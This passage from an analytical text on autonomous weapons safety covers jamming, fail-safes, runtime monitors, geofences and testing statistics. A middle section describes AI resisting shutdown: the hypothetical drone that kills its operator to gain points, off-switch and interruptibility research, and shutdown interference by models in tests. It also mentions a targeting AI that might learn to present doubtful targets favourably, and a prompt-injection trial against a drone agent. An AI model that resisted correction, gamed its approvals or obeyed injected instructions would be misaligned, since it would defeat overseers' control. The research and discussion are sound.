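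| Continue | Doesn't end the attack, but prevents anyone from calling it off | Can move the attack to the wrong place | An unexploded drone may still be live |

Jamming and spoofing may work best together. In December 2011, Iran displayed a nearly intact RQ-170, an American surveillance drone. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that Iranian forces had jammed the drone's communications, which put it on autopilot, and then sent it false satellite signals so that it landed in Iran instead of at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction. Even if they were right, a drone that relies on satellite navigation alone to return to base is vulnerable to this kind of attack.

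An operator can stop a weapon remotely either by sending a stop command or by ceasing to send a coded signal that the weapon needs to keep attacking. If the enemy jams the link, a weapon that needs a stop command carries on and nobody can call it back, while one that needs the permission signal stops. Requiring permission is therefore safer for civilians, but it also gives the enemy an easy defence. The first version of the American directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012, required designers to ensure that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms would not select new targets by themselves if communications failed.

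Self-destruction doesn't need a link, but the mechanism may fail. The 1996 rules on landmines therefore require two mechanisms in anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or guns. No more than 10% of the mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that makes it harmless, for example when its battery runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup can fail in at most 1% of cases, since 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. This calculation doesn't hold if the same damp or the same bad batch of parts disables both.

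### Why jamming pushes designers to drop the link

In Ukraine, jamming has made cautious fallbacks less practical, because a drone that goes home or disarms itself whenever it loses contact is of little use against an enemy with a jammer in every strongpoint. The Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, and Russian electronic warfare was a major cause.

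Software can guide the drone over the last stretch despite the jammer. Bondar, the analyst who commented on the Zaporizhzhia strike, estimated in 2025 that this raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs about 1.3 drones per hit instead of 6.7. Few commanders would give up that advantage to keep the ability to call off a strike in its final seconds.

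As jammers spread, drones lose their radio link further from the target, perhaps before their small cameras can show the operator anything worth marking. Designers therefore have a reason to let the software find the target too. Once the software can do that, the radio is mostly a burden, because it adds weight and its transmissions help the enemy find the drone and its pilot. The drones that Russia sent to Zaporizhzhia had no antennas.

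Drones can resist jamming without being autonomous. Both armies fly drones that unreel a thin optical fibre behind them, and no jammer can interfere with the signal inside it. The operator keeps a clear picture and can turn the drone away until the last moment. But the fibre adds weight, can snag or break, and commonly limits the drone to 10 or 20 kilometres. The case for removing the operator's link is therefore weak near the front and much stronger for long flights.

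A designer could also leave out the transmitter but keep a small receiver for a stop command. The receiver would not reveal the drone's position, and it would work wherever the jamming was weak, which may be most of the route. Armies have a reason to dislike this too, because an enemy who learned the code could stop every drone that used it. If each drone had its own code, an enemy who learned one could stop only that drone.

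### The gun at Lohatla

On October 12, 2007, a South African anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. It was a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre Oerlikon, the last in a line of eight guns standing 20 metres apart. According to the defence minister's statement to parliament, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007), the gun jammed and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew fired again, the gun swung all the way to the left, and one barrel sent 15 to 20 shots along the line.

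Accounts of the burst differ. Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) relayed an early report that the gun had fired hundreds of shells while an officer tried and failed to stop it. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reported that the burst lasted an eighth of a second, while Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reported eight shells in two seconds. Each barrel of this gun fires about 550 rounds a minute, or nine a second, so 15 to 20 shots would take about two seconds. Even two seconds was too short for anyone in the crew to understand what was happening and stop it.

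The gun was in manual mode, although people sometimes tell this as the story of a robot that turned on its makers. In that mode, the crew aims the gun and clamps it in place, whereas in electric mode a computer keeps the barrels within boundaries the crew has set.

According to Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, a military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, a broken connection between the lever that selects the hand drive and the gearbox that turns the gun. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa about a similar pin failure in another country. The police also found a mechanical fault, and no human negligence or software error.

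Richard Young, an engineer who ran a defence electronics company, had suspected more than that from the start. He told the technology news site ITWeb that during upgrade trials in the 1990s he had seen a gun go out of control several times and knock down the steel poles testers had put up to restrain it. He said he had also heard at the time that Oerlikon had warned that the gun was not designed for fully automatic control. After the board reported, Young still believed that someone had been negligent. His information suggested that the gun's end-stops, which are barriers at the edges of the permitted arc, were missing. He said they would have halted the swing and cut off the mounting's electrical and hydraulic power.

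In Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007), the soldiers' union blamed the guns' age and maintenance. According to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*, the defence force had finished its report but not released it, and opposition MP Pieter Groenewald asked why the gun's fixed safety pins had not confined it to its firing area.

The sheared pins on other guns are good evidence for the board's explanation of what broke, but they don't explain why nothing else stopped the gun. Young's criticism on that point is still unanswered. A software boundary would probably not have helped, because the computer moves the gun through its drive and can't control it if the drive is broken. An end-stop doesn't depend on the gearbox, the computer or the crew's reactions, so it would have protected the other crews whether the board or Young was right about the cause.

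### A simple monitor for a complex controller

No metal block can hold a drone inside an area, so its boundary has to be in software. Engineers still try to keep that software independent of the program that flies the drone, and simple enough for them to check thoroughly. They call this runtime assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a main controller, which may be a person or a neural network that nobody can fully verify, together with a monitor and a backup controller. In the basic version, the following steps repeat many times a second:

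1. The main controller proposes a command, such as "turn left".
2. The monitor reads the vehicle's position, speed and other measurements.
3. It calculates whether the backup could still keep the vehicle within its limits if the command went ahead.
4. If so, the command passes through unchanged.
5. If not, the backup takes over with a simple manoeuvre, such as braking or circling.
6. The main controller gets control back once the vehicle is safe again, or only after a person or a set condition releases it.

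Some versions alter the main controller's command as little as necessary instead of replacing it.

The third step matters because a vehicle can be within its limits and already beyond rescue. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit the wall, but no driver could prevent the crash. A vehicle moving at speed *v* that can brake at a rate *a* needs a distance of *v*² / (2*a*) to stop. A drone flying at 20 metres a second that can brake at 5 metres a second squared needs

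20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres.

If the monitor takes half a second to respond, a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 10 metres before it starts braking and another 40 before it stops, so the monitor's response must begin at least 50 metres before the boundary. At 30 metres a second, it must begin 105 metres before. A fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air, so its backup has to be a turn into a safe circle.

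A system of this kind saved an American student pilot in May 2016. The pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft shouted over the radio for the pilot to recover. The automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

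The US Air Force has since used the method to test AI pilots. Its X-62A, a modified F-16, has "safety trips" that check more than 200 limits. The aviation news site The Air Current explains that when the aircraft nears a limit, it disengages the experimental software, steadies itself and hands control to a human pilot. Engineers had proved this system in the late 1990s and did not change it when they installed the AI. They changed more than 100,000 lines of other flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. The pilots on board could also disengage the AI independently, but the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that they never had to do so during the dogfights.

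The X-62A demonstrates the method's main advantage, which is that engineers can rewrite the complicated part repeatedly without proving the monitor again, as long as the aircraft still behaves as the monitor's calculations assume. But an attack drone has no pilot to take over, so its backup must be able to end the flight safely by itself.

The monitor also depends on accurate measurements. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compared two ways of keeping small drones apart when satellite navigation was unreliable. Both used the same estimate of the danger. Blocking the controller's unsafe commands made no measurable difference, but correcting the positions it received, by assuming the worst case, cut near-collisions by 90%. According to the study, blocking failed because stopping individual commands disrupted avoidance manoeuvres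 that the controller had learned to carry out over many steps. Engineers who add an override to a trained system therefore need to test the two together, since even an override that seems certain to help may have no effect.

### Geofences and the ethical governor

A software monitor is well suited to enforcing a geofence, a boundary drawn on the drone's map. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a flight in which a pilot flew the X-62A towards such a boundary. The software gradually took more control and turned the jet parallel to the line. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll the jet across the line, but the software kept it from crossing.

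The fence works equally well when a language model gives the orders, as long as the model can't change it. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) reports a flight in which a script ordered a real drone to a point 30 metres outside its fence. The server that passes on commands rejected the order, and the drone held its position and later landed. In another trial, someone planted a malicious instruction for the language model to find, and the model rejected it. This protection is weaker because it depends on the judgment of the system the attacker is trying to mislead, and it was tested in only a single trial on a real aircraft.

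An enemy can still defeat a geofence by spoofing. If false satellite signals place the drone two kilometres west of its true position, the monitor will enforce a boundary two kilometres out of place. A second source of position, such as a camera that compares the ground with stored pictures, can reveal the mismatch.

Arkin's "ethical governor", the proposed software veto on unlawful attacks, has the structure of a runtime monitor. Arkin named it after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines from running too fast. An attack must break no prohibition, and at least one order must require it. The governor then weighs the expected harm to civilians against the target's military importance, and can choose a different weapon or withhold fire. In 2008, The New York Times described a simulation in which the software passed up a tank beside a cemetery where civilians had gathered and fired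 at another tank standing alone in a field.

The simulation supplied the fact that the people were civilians, which is the hard part to establish in practice. Watt's device could limit the engine's speed because it turned with the engine and so measured that speed directly, but no sensor measures surrender, or whether a person carrying a rifle means to fight. A monitor can enforce limits on position, time, height and number of shots, and it can use a map to locate hospitals, though the map may be out of date. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that monitors have mainly guarded against things like collisions, and tries to extend them to whether a vehicle can still complete its journey and avoid restricted areas, which are also matters of place and quantity.

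Programmers can give the governor image recognition to supply the missing facts, but it then has the same weakness as the targeting software it checks. Suppose the targeting software wrongly selects one civilian vehicle in 1,000, and the governor catches 90% of those mistakes. One vehicle in 10,000 gets through. If the governor uses the same camera and similar training pictures, it will repeat many of the mistakes. If it catches only 10% of them, nine vehicles in 10,000 get through, compared with ten if there were no governor. A heat sensor or a radar would make a better check than a second program analysing the same picture.

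### Why a machine might resist being stopped

All these stops depend on the weapon's software doing nothing to defeat them. Today's simple munitions meet this condition because they don't represent their own off switch. An AI system that makes plans to achieve a goal may not, because being switched off would usually prevent it from achieving the goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Such a system could therefore resist being switched off without fearing death or disliking people.

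*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that because most goals take time to achieve, anyone who can switch a system off before then makes success less likely, which gives the system a reason to reduce the chance that they will. It could do this without violence, by persuading its overseers, making itself indispensable, or ensuring that switching it off never seems necessary. For instance, a targeting program trained to get its proposals approved might learn to present doubtful targets more favourably.

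The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has argued that such tendencies are weaker than people assume. Gallow finds that if we picked an agent's desires at random, we should not think the chance that it would act to preserve itself is more than even. Clark replies that the argument for expecting them doesn't depend on random desires, since stopping a system early hinders any goal that needs it to keep running. That is right, but it shows only that the system has a reason to resist. Clark accepts that this reason may be too weak to change what the system does, and that it is an open question whether today's leading models treat shutdown as a bad outcome. Some recent language models have interfered with their own shutdown in artificial tests, but such tests are a poor guide to how often models would do so in ordinary use.

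The best-known military example is a story about events that never happened. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, head of AI testing and operations for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a drone assigned to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. The drone scored points for each site it destroyed, but a human operator could forbid an attack. In the story, the drone killed the operator because the refusals kept it from scoring points. When its trainers deducted points for killing the operator, it destroyed the tower that relayed the operator's messages.

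Many news outlets reported this as a real simulation. The Air Force denied the reports, and a spokesperson called the scenario a "hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation" (Demarest, 2023, *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*). Hamilton then said he had misspoken, that the Air Force had never run the experiment, and that nobody needed to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

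The thought experiment illustrates a flaw in the scoring. Suppose each of ten sites is worth 10 points and the operator forbids three attacks. A drone that obeys scores 70 instead of 100, so it can gain 30 points by preventing the operator from intervening. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator would outweigh that gain, but destroying the tower that relays the operator's orders still carries no penalty, and trainers can't anticipate every such loophole.

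The story also depends on the drone being free to attack unless somebody forbids it. If the weapon could fire only after receiving a coded approval, killing the operator or destroying the tower would leave it unable to fire. The remaining danger would be a forged approval, which engineers can guard against by keeping the code and the firing circuit where the planning software can't reach them.

### The off-switch game

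Another approach is to design a machine that has an incentive to leave its off switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a simple model of a robot and a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

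For example, suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

on average. Switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, a human who knows which case is true will allow the good action and prevent the bad one, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does best by leaving its off switch in working order, because the human's decision gives it information that it lacks.

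Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice 20% of the time. The good action goes ahead in 80% of the cases where it should, and the bad one in 20% of the cases where it shouldn't. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) = 4.8 − 1.6 = 3.2.

That is still better than acting or switching off. The result changes as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good.

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a human who is always right | Wait for a human who errs 20% of the time | Best choice with the human who errs |
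|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 3.2 | Wait |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 5.6 | Wait |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 6.8 | Act |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 8 | Act |

A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting for a perfect human, and loses 2 points by waiting for one who sometimes errs. With these payoffs, the robot bypasses the fallible human once its confidence passes 8/9 (about 89%). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that waiting for a fully rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad. If the robot is certain, waiting is as good as the best alternative only when the human is fully rational.

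A machine should sometimes ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. Adults can also be unreliable. In drone experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, people who had received random advice from a robot were right only about half the time. With a human who errs 50% of the time, waiting is worth −1 in the first row of the table, so the robot should switch itself off. In the second row, waiting is worth 2, and the robot should act. A rushed, badly informed operator therefore makes supervision less effective and also gives the machine less reason to accept it.

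Later work has made the model more general. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves it for any pattern of beliefs and human errors. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, with an imperfect human, the machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, though the row for 0.9 shows that uncertainty is not always enough.

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the machine knows. In Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, each side knows something that the other doesn't. A human wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system is running. The machine knows only whether the program it has for the job is an old or a modern one. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

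| Operating system | Old program | Modern program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits, the human does best by refusing on version 1 and agreeing on version 2, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the machine runs the old program without asking and waits only with the modern one, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The best joint plan therefore has the machine act without consulting a perfectly rational human half the time. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information, or the machine less, can make the machine defer less often.

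A loitering munition is in a similar position because it has the latest view of the target, while the commander knows where friendly troops and civilians are supposed to be. In the model, one side can solve this by passing on everything it knows so that the other can decide, but a jammed radio link rules that out. An army could still require the weapon always to wait, accepting a lower average result to ensure that it never acts without approval. In the file example, this would lower the average by 0.75 points, which may be acceptable when the worst outcome is the death of a family rather than a computer crash.

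### Learning from interruptions

A machine that learns by trial and error can come to avoid its off switch without reasoning about it. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong imagine a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, a person switches it off and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Trips outside therefore earn about 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners wanted it to fetch boxes. A robot that could disable the switch might learn to do that instead.

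Orseau and Armstrong call a learning agent safely interruptible if it ends up behaving as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether it does depends on its learning algorithm. Q-learning updates its estimate of an action's value using the best action available next, whether or not the agent takes it, so a forced stop doesn't lower the estimate. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if that action is forced, so interruptions distort what the agent learns. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

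The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation without limit, and early interruptions must not be so frequent that they prevent this. A robot in a simulated warehouse can meet these conditions, but a weapon in a real town can't keep trying every action. The result also doesn't cover an agent that works out from other knowledge that a switch exists and what it does. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments that includes a button for disabling interruptions, lists policy gradients, another family of algorithms, among those that need changes to be safely interruptible. Companies now commonly use methods from that family to train language models.

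Newspapers called Orseau and Armstrong's work Google's "big red button". *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) objects that a kill switch is easy to install and that the hard part is training an agent not to avoid it. The paper extends the problem to agents that learn together, each of which may learn from interruptions of the others as well as its own. A drone swarm that kept learning in use would face this problem, since stopping one drone could teach the rest to avoid whatever had preceded the stop. Freezing the software before launch removes the risk during a mission, but the developers still have to check what the drones learned in training.

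## Testing the weapon before it is fielded

Timers, geofences and frozen software protect people only if they work, so an army needs to test them before a war. Testing can prove that a weapon has a fault but not that it has none, because testers can't try every situation that might arise in battle. If the trials resemble real use, however, a long run of successes puts an upper limit on how often the weapon is likely to fail.

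A thorough test programme runs roughly in this order:

1. List the ways the weapon could do harm.
2. Test its parts separately.
3. Simulate whole missions on a computer.
4. Try the real weapon on a range, with the soldiers who will use it.
5. Have a team play the enemy and try to deceive it.

The US Department of Defense's directive calls for realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries" and for analysis of unanticipated behaviour. Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's AI using new data. But the directive gives no figure for how rare failures must be. Its standard is "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements, and it adds that this doesn't mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never attacking anything. Someone should still write down a figure for each weapon before the trials start, because it is tempting afterwards to accept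 whatever failure rate the trials produce.

### Hazards with no broken part

Engineers traditionally look for hazards by asking what happens if each part breaks. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) explains why this isn't enough for systems that contain AI, which can cause harm even when every component behaves as intended. The paper uses systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method associated with the engineer Nancy Leveson, which treats an accident as a failure of control.

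An STPA team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. It then draws a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. For each command, the team asks whether it would be unsafe if it were missing, given when it shouldn't be, badly timed, or too long or short. Finally, it works out what could cause each unsafe command.

A hypothetical drone arms itself after flying 2 kilometres. Its operator marks a vehicle on a screen and permits an attack. The software steers the drone to the vehicle, and the operator can call off the attack. The losses to prevent are the deaths of civilians and friendly troops.

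| Command | What makes it unsafe | How it happens with every part working | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | Comes too early | The drone circles over friendly troops while it waits for a clear route, and so completes its 2 kilometres above them | Measure distance from the launch point |
| Permit attack | Lasts too long | Artillery destroys the target first, and the drone uses the permission on the next vehicle that matches | Tie each permission to one target and let it expire |
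| Steer to target | Applies to the wrong object | The marked truck goes behind a building, and the software follows the next vehicle to come out, which is a bus | Ask the operator again after any break in view |
| Call off | Comes too late | The video arrives 2 seconds late, so a drone diving at 40 metres a second is 80 metres closer than it looks | Show the operator the last moment for a stop |
| Call off | Never comes | After a change of shift, each of two operators thinks the other has the drone | Make one named operator accept the handover |

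A bench test of the radio, the camera or the fuse would not reveal any of these problems. The Patriot battery had the same kind of hazard in 2003, when it fired because its crew had made it ready. Testers can also derive a field trial from each row of the table, such as making the drone circle before it leaves.

STPA gives no probabilities, so an army can't use it to judge whether the delayed video or the change of shift is the greater risk. Teams using it also find only the hazards they think of. Barrett and colleagues have so far worked out their list of AI-related prompts for one simple control loop. They leave systems with several AI agents for later, so a team analysing a drone swarm would have to extend the method on its own.

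### Parts, simulations and field trials

Testing individual parts is cheap, so engineers can shake a fuse thousands of times or run the recognition software on a large library of labelled pictures. These tests find weak components well but are poor at finding problems in how components work together.

A simulator can test the components together over a million missions, including some too dangerous to stage on a range, such as a column of refugees crossing the search area. But it contains only what its programmers thought to include. If nobody modelled how wet camouflage netting reflects light, a million runs without a failure are no evidence that the weapon can handle wet netting. Simulation is therefore better for finding failures than for proving that they are rare. Testers should also fly some of the simulated missions for real, because if the simulator mispredicts those, its other results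 are less trustworthy.

Field trials add weather, mud and tired soldiers, and recent American trials have exposed problems that tests of individual parts miss. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California and another company's drone boat had then run into it. The report attributed this and another accident to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. It is better for the Navy to find these problems in a trial than in a war. But field trials are slow and expensive, and it takes a great many of them to estimate a failure rate convincingly.

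### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose that a weapon fails with probability *p* in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, testers usually look for the *p* that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. The solution is therefore roughly

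*p* = 3/*n*.

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. To bring it down to 1 in 1,000, testers need

ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2,

which means 2,995 clean trials. A range that managed 12 flights a day would need 250 days. The exact formula gives these results:

| Trials, all clean | Upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures in 10,000 launches at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 9,500 |
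| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 295 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 99 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 1 |

The Swedish drone's correct choice of an armoured vehicle in January 2026 belongs in the top row. A weapon that passed 2,995 trials without a failure could still fail ten times in 10,000 launches, and Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023. The real failure rate may be much lower than this upper bound, and many failures would hurt nobody, but the army can't assume either from the trials alone.

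A single failure raises the total number of trials needed to support the same claim to about 4,740. If engineers fix the fault instead, they have a different weapon and, strictly, the count starts again. The extra testing gives everyone involved a reason to blame an awkward failure on the test range and not count it, so testers should define what counts as a failure before the first flight.

### Trials that don't resemble the battlefield

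The calculation holds only for conditions like those in the trials. Say a drone fails once in 10,000 flights in clear weather and once in 20 in fog. Testers who fly it 2,995 times in clear weather have a 74% chance of seeing no failure at all, and will then report a rate below 1 in 1,000. If one wartime launch in ten takes place in fog, the overall rate is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0051,

or about 51 failures in 10,000 launches, five times the reported maximum. More flights in clear weather wouldn't have helped, whereas 60 flights in fog would have had a 95% chance of revealing the problem.

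Image recognition can be sensitive to changes much subtler than fog. In 2019, Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by following the original instructions as closely as they could. The programs they tested lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new pictures. The change was more obvious for the experimental Air Force program that was right only about 25% of the time, because its developers had trained it on views from one angle and then tested it on views from another.

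Training on more varied pictures helps a lot. In 2021, OpenAI compared its CLIP model, trained on 400 million captioned images, with an older type of network. Both scored 76% on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet, a collection of household objects in odd positions and places, CLIP scored 72% and the older network 33%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 2019 results are a poor guide to what the best software can do now, although a cheap munition may not carry it. The more lasting lesson for testers is that ImageNet, the standard test, did not distinguish a robust program from a fragile one.

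An enemy will also look for conditions in which the software fails. Eykholt and colleagues showed in 2018 that a few black and white stickers could make a program misread a stop sign in about 85% of the video frames taken from a moving car. A paper label reading "iPod" made another program, CLIP, classify an apple as an iPod. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre describes a robot that engineers had spent days training to detect people, but which failed to detect any of the eight US Marines who tried to reach it. Two somersaulted across the ground, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree.

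The 3/*n* rule is no use against such tricks because it describes failures that happen by chance. An enemy who discovers that a cardboard box works will use one every time, so a failure too rare to appear in 2,995 trials can become routine within a week. Testers learn more by measuring how long a skilled team takes to find a trick, and whether the repair also stops similar tricks. The team should have a copy of the weapon and its software, since a real enemy may recover both, as Ukrainian investigators did in Zaporizhzhia.

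### One flaw in a whole fleet

Drones that run the same software share its flaws, so their failures are not independent. An army might launch 1,000 drones a day, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking the wrong thing. If the failures were independent, the army could expect about one a day, and the chance of ten or more on a given day would be about one in ten million. If the failures all came from one flaw, triggered by weather that occurs on one day in 1,000, the long-run average would still be one a day. But there would be no failures on 999 days out of 1,000, and on the remaining day all 1,000 drones would attack the wrong thing.

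Copies of a machine can all make the same mistake at once, which Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, considers a basic difference between machines and soldiers. People make plenty of mistakes, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same one in the same way at the same moment. Supposedly separate safeguards can also share a weakness. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut the main power supply and the tsunami that followed flooded 12 of the 13 backup generators.

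The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats had stopped obeying commands during a US Navy exercise off California that May. The boats ran software from Anduril, an American weapons company, and went idle as a built-in precaution, so the shared fault only stranded them. The same kind of fault would be far more dangerous in a weapon whose software kept attacking.

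An army can reduce the risk by giving different units different recognition software. This costs more and, as with a software veto on attacks, helps little if the programs were trained on the same pictures.

### Whether some accidents are unavoidable

Scharre goes further and argues that no amount of testing will remove the danger. He builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow held that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in.

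The standard example is the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On March 28, 1979, moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. A pressure valve then opened and stuck, and its indicator failed too. All this happened in 13 seconds. The operators, facing about 2,000 alarms, took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Each fault was small and preventable. A test of every pair of parts might still have missed the combination, and a large system has too many combinations to test.

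Scharre concludes that since testing will miss some failures, an army must also limit what a failing weapon can do before someone corrects it. This damage potential, as he calls it, depends on the weapon's task, its surroundings and the time until a person can intervene. The HARM, an American missile that homes in on radars, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a place its crew has chosen. The Harpy searches for more than two and a half hours. If both mistook civilian equipment for enemy radars, the Harpy would have far more chances to find some, though it could still hit only once. A reusable drone with several missiles could keep striking until it had used them all. Twenty such drones with six missiles each and one shared flaw could make 120 wrong strikes. If each drone needed new permission after every strike, they would make at most 20 before a person had a chance to notice.

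Scharre would keep a person in the loop wherever possible, more because people can stop firing after a mistake than because they are accurate. After each Patriot accident, the crew prevented a single wrong shot from becoming a series. However, UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) suggests that teams of humans and machines would not be enough on their own to prevent unintended harm.

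The main reply to Perrow comes from researchers who study organisations with dangerous technology and very good safety records. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) summarises their work on the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and submarines. These organisations defer to whoever knows most about a problem, work hard to learn from failures, and shift authority up or down the hierarchy as the situation requires. Some scholars have proposed them as a model for managing autonomous weapons. After the submarine USS Thresher sank with 129 people aboard in 1963, the Navy introduced a strict certification programme called SUBSAFE, and it has not lost a certified submarine since.

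Perrow's theory becomes almost impossible to refute if its defenders can answer the absence of an accident by saying that one hasn't happened yet. Nearly anything that can happen will happen with enough exposure, so the important difference is between an accident once a month and one once a century, and the Navy has shown that organisations can change that frequency a great deal.

The lesson may not transfer to autonomous weapons. A submarine's crew lives with its reactor for months, practises constantly and can use its judgment when something looks odd. A loitering munition has no crew aboard, spends most of its life in storage and operates while an enemy tries to fool it. Ding also criticises the scope of both theories as applied to military software, and much of the danger is indeed already in the code when a unit receives it. Good habits can improve how an army designs, stores and launches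 such weapons, but they can't replace a person who would notice a problem in flight. Scharre's cap on damage is therefore worth having even if the optimists are mostly right, because it has little downside when the weapon works and helps most when everyone has misjudged the weapon.

### Weapons that first meet in war

Two countries can each test their autonomous weapons thoroughly and still not know what will happen when the weapons meet. For example, one side's patrol drones might point a targeting radar at anything within 10 kilometres, while the other side's drones fire at anything that points a targeting radar at them. Both sides' drones could pass every test at home, but the first time the two patrols met, they would start shooting without an order from either government.

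A joint test would reveal this, but rivals have good reason not to hold one. Scharre points out that a system is open to manipulation if others can predict its behaviour. An enemy who knew the second rule could provoke those drones into firing whenever it suited them. So each side can only test against a guess at the other's software or a copy of its own, which may behave quite differently.

People who fear a "flash war" expect fast exchanges of this kind to grow into a conflict before leaders can react. Like Asaro, they usually point to the stock market's flash crash of 2010. American regulators traced it to one automated program that sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours to sell, after which high-speed trading programs drove prices down further. Later researchers disputed this account, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the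 market. Scharre considers the causes unsettled but thinks it clear that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

The comparison is good evidence that competing programs which work well separately can produce a result nobody wanted, but it is weaker evidence about war. Trading programs can affect one another within milliseconds and need only money to continue. Drones have to fly to their targets, they run out of ammunition, and someone has to launch more, so leaders would often have minutes or hours to intervene. Missile defences and software that attacks computer networks are more like the trading programs.

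War is more dangerous than trading in other respects. Prices recovered most of their losses the same afternoon and exchanges cancelled thousands of trades, but nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Regulators also responded with "circuit breakers", which stop trading when a price moves too fast and did so more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015, but war has no regulator to stop the fighting. The most likely danger is a small automatic clash that leaders then have to interpret during a crisis, with little time and no reason to believe the other side's explanation.

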